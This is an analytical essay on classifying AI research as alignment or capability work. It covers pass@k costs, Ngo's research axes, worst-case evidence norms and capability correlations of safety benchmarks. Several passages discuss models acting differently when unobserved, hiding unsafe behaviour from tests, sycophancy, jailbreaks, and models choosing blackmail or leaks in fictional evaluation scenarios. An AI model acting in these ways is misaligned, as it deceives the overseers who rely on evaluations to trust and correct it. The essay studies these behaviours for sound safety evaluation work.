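Under the cost definition, the same training can count as a capability gain or a capability loss, depending on when users give up. Let the cost of a problem be the number of attempts up to the first success, or N if the problem is still unsolved after N attempts. The average cost is then the sum of 1 − pass@k for every k from 0 to N − 1, which is the area above the pass@k curve. If users give up after 10 attempts, training reduces the average from 8.0 attempts to 4.8, which is a capability gain. If they give up after 100, training raises the average from 19.9 to 40.8, which is a capability loss. The break-even point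 is between 42 and 43 attempts. Most chatbot users stop well before that, so for them the training adds capability.

Under Leike's pair of definitions, the same training looks like alignment. If pass@100 represents what the model could do and pass@1 what it does, the shortfall drops from 94 points to 12. But only 43 points of that drop come from a higher pass@1. The other 39 come from a lower pass@100, which means the model could do less, and it would be strange to reward a team for that. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256, so a model can't improve its score by losing ability. By this measure, all six algorithms still had a gap of more than 40 points on the unseen problems.

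On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, whether training added an ability depends on how many of the base model's outputs were attempts. If only one output in ten was an attempt, the 5% success rate means the model succeeded at half of its attempts. Training that only got it to attempt every problem would raise pass@1 to 50% without adding any ability. This probably explains some of the gain in the real experiments. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and noticed that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

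Even so, people who work on RLVR generally describe it as capability work. Wu and colleagues, who document its losses in detail, introduce it as a promising way to enhance the capabilities of language models. This usage makes practical sense, partly because most users see a single answer and have no automatic way to check it. If a model can produce a hundred answers and five are correct, that is of little use to someone who can't tell which five.

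The other reason is that reliability compounds over long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get each one right the first time. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of finishing, while one that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one in ten trillion chance. A developer would reasonably say that the first model can do the task and the second can't, even if both can sometimes do each step.

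### What a high pass@k leaves uncertain

With enough attempts, a model can solve a problem by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A high AIME score with thousands of attempts could therefore come partly from guessing. Guessing is much less likely to work on programming problems, where the code has to pass tests.

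To check whether correct answers were guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. In a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model gave valid reasoning for five of its six clear cases and the trained model for four of its six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but the AIME sample is very small. Wu and colleagues used far more attempts on some benchmarks, and they acknowledge that checking only final answers can miss wrong reasoning.

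Repeated failure also leaves uncertainty about whether a model can solve a problem. If a model fails 256 times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. After 16,384 failures, the bound is about 0.02%. When a study reports that a model lost or gained the ability to solve a problem, the model's success rate may only have crossed the limit of what that many samples can detect. Any model that gives every token some probability can produce any text, so pass@k would approach 100% as k grows, even for Harding and Sharadin's random model. A claim that a model "could" solve something therefore needs to specify the number of attempts and the sampling procedure.

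The right number of attempts depends on how people will use the model. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 200 programs and keep one that works, so pass@200 is close to that programmer's success rate. A patient asking whether two medicines interact gets one answer and may act on it, so only pass@1 matters. For harmful abilities, Harding and Sharadin point out that one success may be cause for concern even if the model nearly always fails. The foundation could ask applicants to report pass@k at the number of attempts their users are likely to make, and at a much larger number for any task where one success could do serious harm.

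## From properties of systems to categories of research

The definitions so far classify a change to a system, such as the difference between a model before and after training. Funders usually have to classify research projects instead, and other people can use a project's ideas in ways its authors never planned. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) argues that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the terms to kinds of research causes a lot of trouble.

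He thinks both words are useful for describing systems. Machine-learning researchers used to judge a model almost entirely by the tasks they had trained it on. Since language models arrived, they more often assume that performance on many tasks, including ones outside the training, will improve roughly in parallel, so it makes sense to talk about a model's general capability. The word "alignment" draws attention to goals that a network may represent internally and that could differ from the training objective, as with the warehouse robot that learned to fetch red labels.

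Ngo has three objections to classifying research by how people can use it. Under this rule, a project counts as alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AIs more aligned, and as capability research to the extent that they can use it to make AIs more capable.

### Sorting research by its effects

One problem with categorizing research by its effects is that nobody can foresee them well enough. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. Ngo expects a big advance in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful, and he lists several alignment methods, including RLHF, that have already helped capability or plausibly will. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* also describes alignment and capabilities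 as "likely intertwined", and predicts that we would be horrified if we knew in detail how language models calculate their outputs. If their internal workings are that bad, whoever learns to understand them will probably also find ways to make the models work better.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Much depends on their threat models, their accounts of how AI could lead to disaster. Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, considers most existing research useless or harmful. Christiano has defended research on RLHF and on language-model agents (systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks). The two could agree on everything a paper led to and still disagree about whether it helped. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* adds that most of the ways research could advance alignment haven't happened yet,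 so people can reason their way to any verdict, and they want a favourable one for their own work.

Ngo's other objection is that, for people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), most machine-learning research should count as neither alignment nor capability. He calls it applications research. It improves performance in a fairly narrow domain, such as spotting cracks in railway track, and is unlikely to generalise very far. Whether it is counted separately affects the statistics people quote about the relative size of the two fields. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 20 work on alignment. If the other 980 all work on capability, the ratio of capability to alignment researchers is 49 to 1. If 880 of them do applications research, only 100 work on capability and the ratio is 5 to 1.

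A third category deals with the problem of applications research. The effects of research are partly predictable. A new pretraining method is clearly more likely to advance general capability than a better crack detector, and funders make such forecasts all the time. The disagreement over threat models is harder to resolve, because learning more about a paper's effects won't settle whether they were good.

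### Average cases, worst cases and the study of cognition

Ngo's replacement classifies research by its focus and method. One of his two axes runs from the average case to the worst case, with a "pessimistic" case in between. Most machine-learning research is meant to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice.

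A model that does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000 has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without incident, but if it has a million conversations a day, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times daily. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, can find some of these cases, but Ngo notes that the testers' abilities limit what they find. Mathematical proofs of safety would need research breakthroughs, partly because nobody knows how to state most of the properties formally. He compares the situation to computer security. Ideally, every software engineer would build secure systems by default, but in practice security takes different skills and usually gets neglected unless some team has it as a main priority.

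The other axis runs from engineering through behaviourist science to cognitivist science. Engineers mainly try to make things work, and scientists try to understand how they work. Ngo thinks "science" alone is too broad a criterion, because a better understanding of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, will mostly lead to better optimisers. So he divides science into the study of behaviour and the study of cognition, using terms from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could describe only patterns of behaviour, not the mental states behind them. Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses to stimuli couldn't explain how people handle such a wide range of new sentences, and Jane Goodall and others observed animal behaviour too sophisticated for Skinner's theory. Psychologists eventually studied behaviour and cognition together.

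Ngo thinks machine learning today resembles psychology in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data determine behaviour, which is sensible for narrow tasks. But he argues that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, its behaviour becomes increasingly hard to predict without considering the cognition inside it.

These are four of the nine fields he places on the axes:

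| Field | What its researchers do | Kind of work | Case in focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Train bigger models with more data and computing power | Engineering | Average |
| RLHF | Train models towards outputs that people prefer | Engineering | Pessimistic |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what computations a trained network performs | Cognitivist science | Pessimistic |
| Agent foundations | Develop a general theory of agents and their goals | Cognitivist science | Worst |

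Ngo defines alignment research as work that leans toward cognitivist science and the worst case, and capability research as work that leans toward engineering and the average case. The two features of alignment research belong together because observers can learn little from the behaviour of a model that behaves well whenever it expects a check. To find out what it would do when it doesn't expect one, they need some understanding of what goes on inside it.

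Fields at the two extremes are easier to rank than those in between. If each axis is scored from 0 to 2 (Ngo himself gives no scores), scaling totals 0 and agent foundations totals 4, while adversarial robustness, concept-based interpretability and scalable oversight tie at 2. Adversarial robustness defends models against inputs designed to make them fail. Ngo calls it engineering because the best defences are fairly hacky, but it focuses on the worst case. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts inside a network but focuses on the average case. Scalable oversight develops ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check. Doubling the weight of the worst-case axis puts adversarial robustness ahead of the other two, and doubling the weight of the cognition axis instead puts concept-based interpretability ahead. Scaling and agent foundations stay at the two ends under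 any positive weights. Ngo calls the exact placement of fields inherently subjective and expects it to change over time.

Ngo's axes can also reverse a verdict about a system. The nested-set decomposition attributed 92% of the gain from the foundation applicants' method to alignment. But a training method that gets more summaries to the right length is engineering, and it focuses on ordinary requests, so on Ngo's axes it belongs close to scaling. If it works only for summaries, it is applications research. Both verdicts can be right, since one describes the change in the model and the other describes the kind of work that produced it. A foundation that asks only "Is this alignment?" won't know which of the two the applicants' answer describes.

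Predictions about effects still matter in this scheme, because Ngo favours the alignment corner on the grounds that work there tends to be valuable for preventing catastrophe. That prediction is easier to make for a kind of research than for a single project, but people can still dispute it. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may think agent foundations will produce nothing useful in time. Ngo accepted in the comments that a project's position on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible the project is.

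### Proposed changes to the axes

A reader who later reviewed the post thought Ngo's axes pointed the right way, but wanted to reframe both and add two more.

The reviewer would replace Ngo's distinction between cognitivist and behaviourist research with one between gears-level and surface-level research. Gears-level research explains the mechanism that produces a result. The two distinctions differ because a study can look inside a network and still be surface-level, for example if it reports only that increasing one internal parameter improves performance.

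The reviewer would also replace the distinction between worst and average cases with one between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and repair the system after them, as with a spam filter. A robust method is necessary when even one failure is too many. The reviewer would make this change partly because "average" doesn't specify which situations are being averaged. Rare failures can also have a systematic cause. For example, a payment system that fails once in 10,000 transfers may be failing every time the recipient's name is longer than 40 letters.

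One of the additions is whether research studies both the AI and the human or only one of them. Alignment is a relation between the two, and humans are often confused about their own preferences. The father who wanted a chess program to teach his daughter, for example, might not be able to say when it should let her win. Research that studies only the program doesn't address this confusion. The reviewer hopes for a theory of agents that applies to both humans and AIs.

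The last proposed axis is precise versus vague. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training, are precise without explaining any mechanism, so precision isn't sufficient. The reviewer also doubted that precision needed its own axis, since a method probably has to be precise to be robust.

The reviewer concedes that gears-level and robust research helps capability too, but says surface-level, fragile research is often enough to advance capability and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. This seems a better argument for the axes than claiming that alignment research doesn't help capability. A company can improve a chatbot by trying fifty changes and keeping whichever work, without needing to find out why. The same procedure is dangerous for a system whose first serious failure can't be undone. The argument assumes that solving alignment requires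 robustness, and people who expect to catch and repair failures as they occur will reject that.

### Sorting research by the researcher's goal

Another reader preferred to define research by its goals, so that it counts as alignment research if researchers are primarily trying to make AIs aligned, and as capability research if they are primarily trying to make AIs more capable. The reader wanted people to stop focusing on how to train an AGI and start thinking about whether one would be aligned if their colleagues built it with current methods. Moving from scalable oversight to agent foundations seemed unimportant to the reader by comparison, and the reader suspected that such moves might even be harmful.

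The main advantage of the definition is that motives are easy to state, and people usually do state them. Researchers can also judge their own motives more easily than they can predict the long-term impact of their work or place it in Ngo's table.

Ngo replied that many interpretability researchers simply want to understand how neural networks work, which isn't primarily an alignment goal. The reader was happy to call this basic science, neither alignment nor capability. Ngo brought up Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who he thinks has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he counts as an alignment researcher. Ngo has talked to Olah and is confident that he cares about alignment, but can't tell whether curiosity makes up 10% of his motivation or 90%. Oddly, the definition also implies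 that a team training one of the world's most capable models to study it for alignment is doing alignment research, even if a competitor running exactly the same training for profit is doing capability research.

Ngo also worried that the definition would reward professed beliefs, with foundations' many alignment grants going to people who express "the right shibboleths". He thinks communities that admit people by their beliefs become factional. He also thinks curiosity is one of the best predictors of a breakthrough, and would rather see an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. Another commenter would make the opposite choice and cited Sam Marks's work on making interpretability techniques useful, but acknowledged that this work builds on research by people who weren't aiming at a particular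 use.

TW123, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue about alignment and capabilities are often really wondering whether someone is a good person for doing the research. If so, defining the two kinds of research by motive makes these arguments worse, because anyone who disputes the label is accusing the researcher of insincerity.

The reader who proposed the definition agreed that it shouldn't decide grants, and said that grantmakers should judge a proposal by whether the research seems useful for alignment. The definition was meant for urging people to change what they work on. This division is sensible, since people know their own motives and a foundation doesn't. But "useful for alignment" is a prediction about effects, so it depends on threat models, which people disagree about. In the same discussion, a commenter named Habryka called Olah's work interesting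 but close to irrelevant to alignment. Asked whether this was because of Olah's motives, Habryka said it came from his own detailed models of the alignment problem. Ngo had read the same work and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A foundation that judges proposals by usefulness should therefore say which threat models it is using, or choose reviewers who hold different ones.

### Showing what a system cannot be made to do

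Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes safety research from mainstream AI research by what each has to demonstrate. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that nobody can make the system do certain things, and they must bound its worst outcomes.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One working example of malware proves that a model can write malware, but no number of refusals proves that it can't. Navaie points out that even a 0.1% risk could conceal a catastrophe, and that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Navaie cites the aircraft design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to calculate a similar figure for advanced AI.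 From this analogy, Navaie concludes that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the more severe and irreversible a failure would be.

The two requirements are independent. A red team that reports only the average success rate of its attacks is looking for an absence but gives average-case evidence. A company that shows its delivery robot still arrives in the worst storm of the year gives worst-case evidence of an ability. Ngo's and Navaie's schemes share the worst-case axis, but Ngo asks for the study of cognition, while Navaie asks for evidence of absence, which could come from severe tests of behaviour alone. Ngo would probably object that behaviour doesn't reveal a model's motives. Navaie's requirements have the practical advantage of applying to a specific claim, so a reviewer can check whether a paper's evidence matches its conclusion without first deciding which field the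 paper belongs to.

Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for evidence of this kind. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the four on RLHF or the two on mechanistic interpretability did. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. One person did all the coding in this pilot, and two papers are too few to show much about interpretability. By Navaie's confidence-interval method, zero out of two is compatible with a field in which 65% of papers report worst cases. Still, the result illustrates how a field can be close to Ngo's alignment corner because of the questions it studies, while its individual papers report only averages.

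### Several ideals called alignment

Definitions by effect and by motive both depend on what "aligned" means. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that researchers use the word for at least three ideals, which differ in what should be aligned and what it should be aligned to. The last column of the table applies each ideal to the example of training a language model to invent fewer facts.

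| Ideal | Object | Standard | Fewer invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on a task | The developers' intentions | Progress |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | A moral or social standard from outside | Progress, since less misinformation spreads |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very advanced AI is optimising for | Targets that don't involve taking over | Possibly a step back, since the model becomes more competent |

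On the task-reliability ideal, as Jha and colleagues describe it, aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. Alignment research and capability research are then the same thing, much as the chess sceptic claimed. People who worry about takeover, by contrast, fear competence directed at the wrong goal, so they may object to a more accurate model unless its developers also take specific countermeasures.

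The ideals may rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several of them. But they argue that even a shared project like outside testing can go wrong when the word is ambiguous, because an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the regulator was worried about demographic bias. This example shows that the ambiguity can do damage, but the paper doesn't measure how often the ideals conflict. They suggest that researchers find out how far training a model not to invent facts also improves the abilities it would need to deceive its overseers. Until somebody does, the conflict in the last row of the table is plausible but unproven.

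The ambiguity also causes problems for the definition by motive. Two researchers could both sincerely say their goal is alignment, even if one works to make models better informed about the world and the other thinks that work is dangerous. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers say what they are aligning and to what, and use narrower names for the properties they measure in today's models. A foundation could ask for both in its application form.

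Ngo (2026) is more pessimistic about the phrase "alignment research". In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts a community thinks with, he lists the phrase, along with "AGI timelines" and others, among concepts so vague or confused that it is hard to think clearly about AGI while relying on them. He links the phrase to his own 2024 post.

This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. The earlier post already called the concept "fairly confused", but it offered a better definition because Ngo didn't expect people to stop using the phrase. In 2026 he neither repeats the definition nor withdraws it, and he urges researchers to develop different concepts until these can replace the old ones. His view of which work is promising seems to have changed less, since he still praises research on agent foundations, the field he had put in the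 alignment corner. He also praises work that understands models in terms of personas. A commenter, leogao, replied that this work hadn't yet produced anything of value as far as he could tell, and that even the typical safety work at AI companies does more good. He argued that the alignment of current models matters more directly if powerful AI arrives soon. So which safety research someone thinks is worth doing can depend on when they expect powerful AI, rather than on the contents of any paper.

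### One interpretability study, three verdicts

An invented study shows how much the classifications can differ. A researcher suspects that her team's summarising model behaves differently when it detects signs that its work will be checked. She records the network's internal activity on 5,000 requests that look like tests and 5,000 that look like ordinary use, and finds a pattern that distinguishes the two. Strengthening the pattern makes the model's summaries more careful, and suppressing it makes them careless. She publishes the method because she is curious about how networks represent their situation.

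The effects depend on who uses the result. A product team might strengthen the pattern permanently, so that the model is always as careful as it would be in a test. If this raises the number of competent summaries from 800 to 880 per 1,000 requests, and a quarter of the competent summaries still have three sentences, the gain is 0.14 bits of capability and none of alignment. A safety team might use the pattern to find requests where the model ignores instructions when it expects no check, and then train it to follow them. If the number of competent summaries stays at 800 but the number of those with three sentences rises from 200 to 400, the gain is one bit of alignment. Both teams would be using the same paper, and nobody would know when the grant was made which of them would read it.

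If we classify research by motive, the study is neither alignment nor capability research, because the researcher ran it out of curiosity. The same study would be alignment research if a colleague ran it to catch deceptive models.

On Ngo's axes, the study is cognitivist because it examines internal activity. Its subject is behaviour that a model might show only when unobserved, which is a worst-case concern, but its results are averages over thousands of requests. The study therefore belongs on the alignment side of the table, though not in the corner.

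| Basis | What the foundation has to know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Who will use the result, and how | Capability or alignment, depending on the user |
| Motive | Why the researcher did the study | Neither |
| Ngo's axes | What the study examines, and which cases it covers | Towards alignment |

The study's design is also the only one of these the foundation can change before it pays. It could make the grant conditional on a search for the worst cases, which are requests where the pattern is absent but the model still behaves differently because it expects no check. That would move the study closer to Ngo's alignment corner and produce Navaie's kind of evidence about where the detector fails. The researcher could be just as curious, and the product team could still use her findings.

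## Testing whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Ngo objected to classifying research by its effects because nobody can foresee them well enough, but some effects can be measured once a model exists. Developers often cite a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) as evidence that the model has become safer or better aligned, and the foundation's applicants might do the same. But if bigger and better-trained models score higher on that benchmark anyway, a higher score could mean only that the model has become more capable.

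In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They think this is easier to do with AI than with ordinary computers, where people can readily tell a faster machine from a more secure one.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

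Ren and colleagues start with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. These include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise benchmarks with widely spread scores would count for more.

They then combine the columns into one capabilities score per model. If z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, then

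capabilities score = Σ w · z

added up over the 12 benchmarks. The weights come from the table's first principal component, which is the choice of weights that spreads the models' totals as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others, so a single total captures most of the differences between them. It accounts for 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which have also had fine-tuning to converse or follow instructions. The scores are only relative. Among the chat models, they run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

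The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call this the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage. Before ranking, they reverse any benchmark on which a high score means something bad, so that a higher score is always safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

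The paper offers two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability falls in this range is about as close to general capability as one capability test is to another. The paper treats any correlation below 40% as low.

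The 40% cutoff is quite rough. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0% to 70%. They aren't independent, either, since eight of them are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes.

### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

These are some of the results for chat models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which are now several generations old.

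| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It picks the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| IFEval | It follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word count | 57.8% |
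| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less bias towards American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| TAP | It resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It gets fewer questions about hazardous biology right | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to general capability. As a check, they compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, where they could find or estimate it. For MT-Bench that correlation was 79.8%, so a developer could have ranked higher mostly by using more computing power in training. This is unsurprising, because a preference score, like the reward in RLHF, combines ability and aim.

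A benchmark's description is a poor guide to how its scores correlate with general capability. AdvGLUE tests resistance to attack by adding misleading typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language questions. Its scores have a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the same kinds of question without the attacks. Scores on jailbreak tests, which also use hostile inputs, correlate negatively with capability.

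ETHICS and the sycophancy test are both classed as machine ethics, but their correlations with general capability have opposite signs. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while the sycophancy test measures how it tends to behave. This matches Christiano's distinction between motive and knowledge. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring the correlations, and their caution seems right given how few benchmarks there are on each side.

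"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" says that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. But the score's correlation with capability is −87.5%, which is as strong as a correlation of +87.5%. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so a team could do well on it by damaging the model's knowledge of everything. Anyone who used the model would probably notice the damage, so this trick is less tempting than passing off a more capable model as a safer one, but a funder who saw only the WMDP score would not notice.

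### Two ways of scoring calibration

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues scored calibration in two ways on the same MMLU questions, subtracting each score from 1 so that higher was better. They then correlated the results with the models' accuracy on MMLU rather than with the capabilities score. For chat models, the correlation was 20.1% using root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error and 95.5% using the Brier score.

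The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. To see why it follows accuracy so closely, group the answers by confidence. If c is the confidence in a group and a is the share of its answers that are right, then

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a · (1 − a)

with each average taken over all the answers. The term with (a − c)² is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The term with a · (1 − a), called refinement, doesn't involve the stated confidence at all. It is largest when half the answers in a group are right and shrinks to zero as nearly all of them become right, so accurate models get a low value almost automatically.

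Two invented models show the effect. Each gives the same confidence for every answer, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Right answers | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 0.10 |

The strong model has a much better Brier score than the weak one, even though only the weak one is perfectly calibrated. The weak model does better on RMS calibration error. In practice, though, RMS calibration error isn't completely independent of accuracy. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 47.9%, above the 40% threshold.

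The Brier score works much better for comparing versions of one model. Suppose a team trains the strong model to state 95% confidence without changing its answers. Its Brier score improves from 0.0575 to 0.0475. The refinement term stays at 0.0475, so the whole improvement comes from better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when comparing techniques on a single model. So a measure can correlate almost perfectly with accuracy across different models and still improve when accuracy stays the same.

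### An audit of newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the relationship in newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Like Ren and colleagues, they arranged every safety score so that higher is safer. They report correlations as decimals, so −0.44 here corresponds to −44% in the earlier study.

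The original panel had up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it grew to 41 models from 12 developers. Both panels were scored on two safety measures. The first was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The second was how well it resisted forbidden requests placed in three published jailbreak templates.

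| Safety measure | Original panel | Enlarged panel | Average within developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |

On the original panel, more capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks. This tendency was much weaker on the enlarged panel, and the 19 new models showed almost no correlation (+0.07). These results don't show that the relationship changed between generations, because the 95% intervals for the change include zero in both the first row (−0.25 to +0.78) and the second (−0.14 to +0.69). The enlarged panel also contains the original models, so it isn't an independent test of the first result.

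Comparing models from the same developer should remove some of the differences in how companies train for safety, but the averages conceal wide variation between developers. For blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.71 among Anthropic's models and +0.59 among OpenAI's, but −0.90 among the Qwen models and −1.00 among Mistral's. Each of these groups has only four to eight models. With four models, a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of perfectly matching or perfectly reversing the capability ranking.

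Models with similar capability scores could also differ greatly in safety. Among three with similar scores on the knowledge tests, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Something other than academic knowledge must explain the differences, perhaps the developers' safety training, though the models could also differ in abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't test, such as planning or using tools.

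Ren and colleagues found negative correlations for all three of their jailbreak tests, but the enlarged panel gives a positive one. The two studies used different attacks, models and measures of capability, so the sign could have changed for several reasons. Either way, the 2024 result does not establish a general rule that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small panel of models can easily mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off between recognising that an activity is harmless and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

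For R-Judge, one of those benchmarks, the correlation with capability depends on the metric, as it did with the Brier score. A model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each is safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless, had a correlation of only +0.16, though it was computed from the same answers. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

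### From a correlation to a classification

A high capabilities correlation shows that a benchmark ranks models in much the same order as general capability. It doesn't show that a method that raises the benchmark score also raises capability. Suppose five models, with 5 as the best rank, are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which is about as high as MT-Bench's.

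Suppose a team finds a method that adds ten points to every model's safety score and changes nothing else. The models' ranks stay the same, so the correlation is still 0.8, even though the method added no capability. A funder who rejected the method because of the benchmark's correlation would be turning down a gain in safety.

If only the developer of the weakest model adopts the method, and the ten points move that model from fourth place on safety to first, the correlation falls from 0.8 to −0.1, even though the questions and the models' capabilities are unchanged. The correlation therefore depends on how each model was trained as well as on the benchmark.

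Ren and colleagues' results also show that a benchmark's correlation with capability depends on which models are tested. IFEval's correlation was 16.6% among base models and 57.8% among chat models, so the 40% cutoff would classify it as distinct from capability only for base models. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models.

Even when a benchmark has a low correlation with general capability, a method that raises its score may still be mostly capability work. For example, a new kind of pretraining might make a model better at everything and also raise its score on a stereotype test that capability normally doesn't affect. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation is also little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation close to zero.

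Ranks also don't show the size of the effect. If the most capable model in a panel scores only two points higher on a safety benchmark than the least capable, capability is unlikely to account for a gain of ten points, however high the correlation. Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope (a large change in safety score for a given change in capability). The foundation could use the slope to predict roughly how much safety gain to expect from a change in capability. Suppose models gain three safety points for each point of capabilities score, and the applicants' method raises safety by ten points and capability by half a point. Capability would predict a gain of 1.5 points, and the other 8.5 would need another explanation. This assumes that a slope measured across many models also holds for a change to one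 of them, which the applicants would need to check.

The correlation is more useful for deciding what to work on. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety score rises reliably with capability, the problem will probably shrink in later models without dedicated safety work, so safety researchers should focus on problems that persist or get worse. On their figures, this reasoning would have favoured work on sycophancy over work on common misconceptions. Redundancy is a good reason not to fund a project, but it doesn't make the project capability research. The argument also depends on the trend continuing, and a worst case missing from ordinary benchmarks could persist while the average score improves.

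### Holding the model fixed

A more direct way to test a method is to apply it to one model and measure the model's safety and capability before and after. In the five-model example, each model would gain ten points in safety, and its capability would not change.

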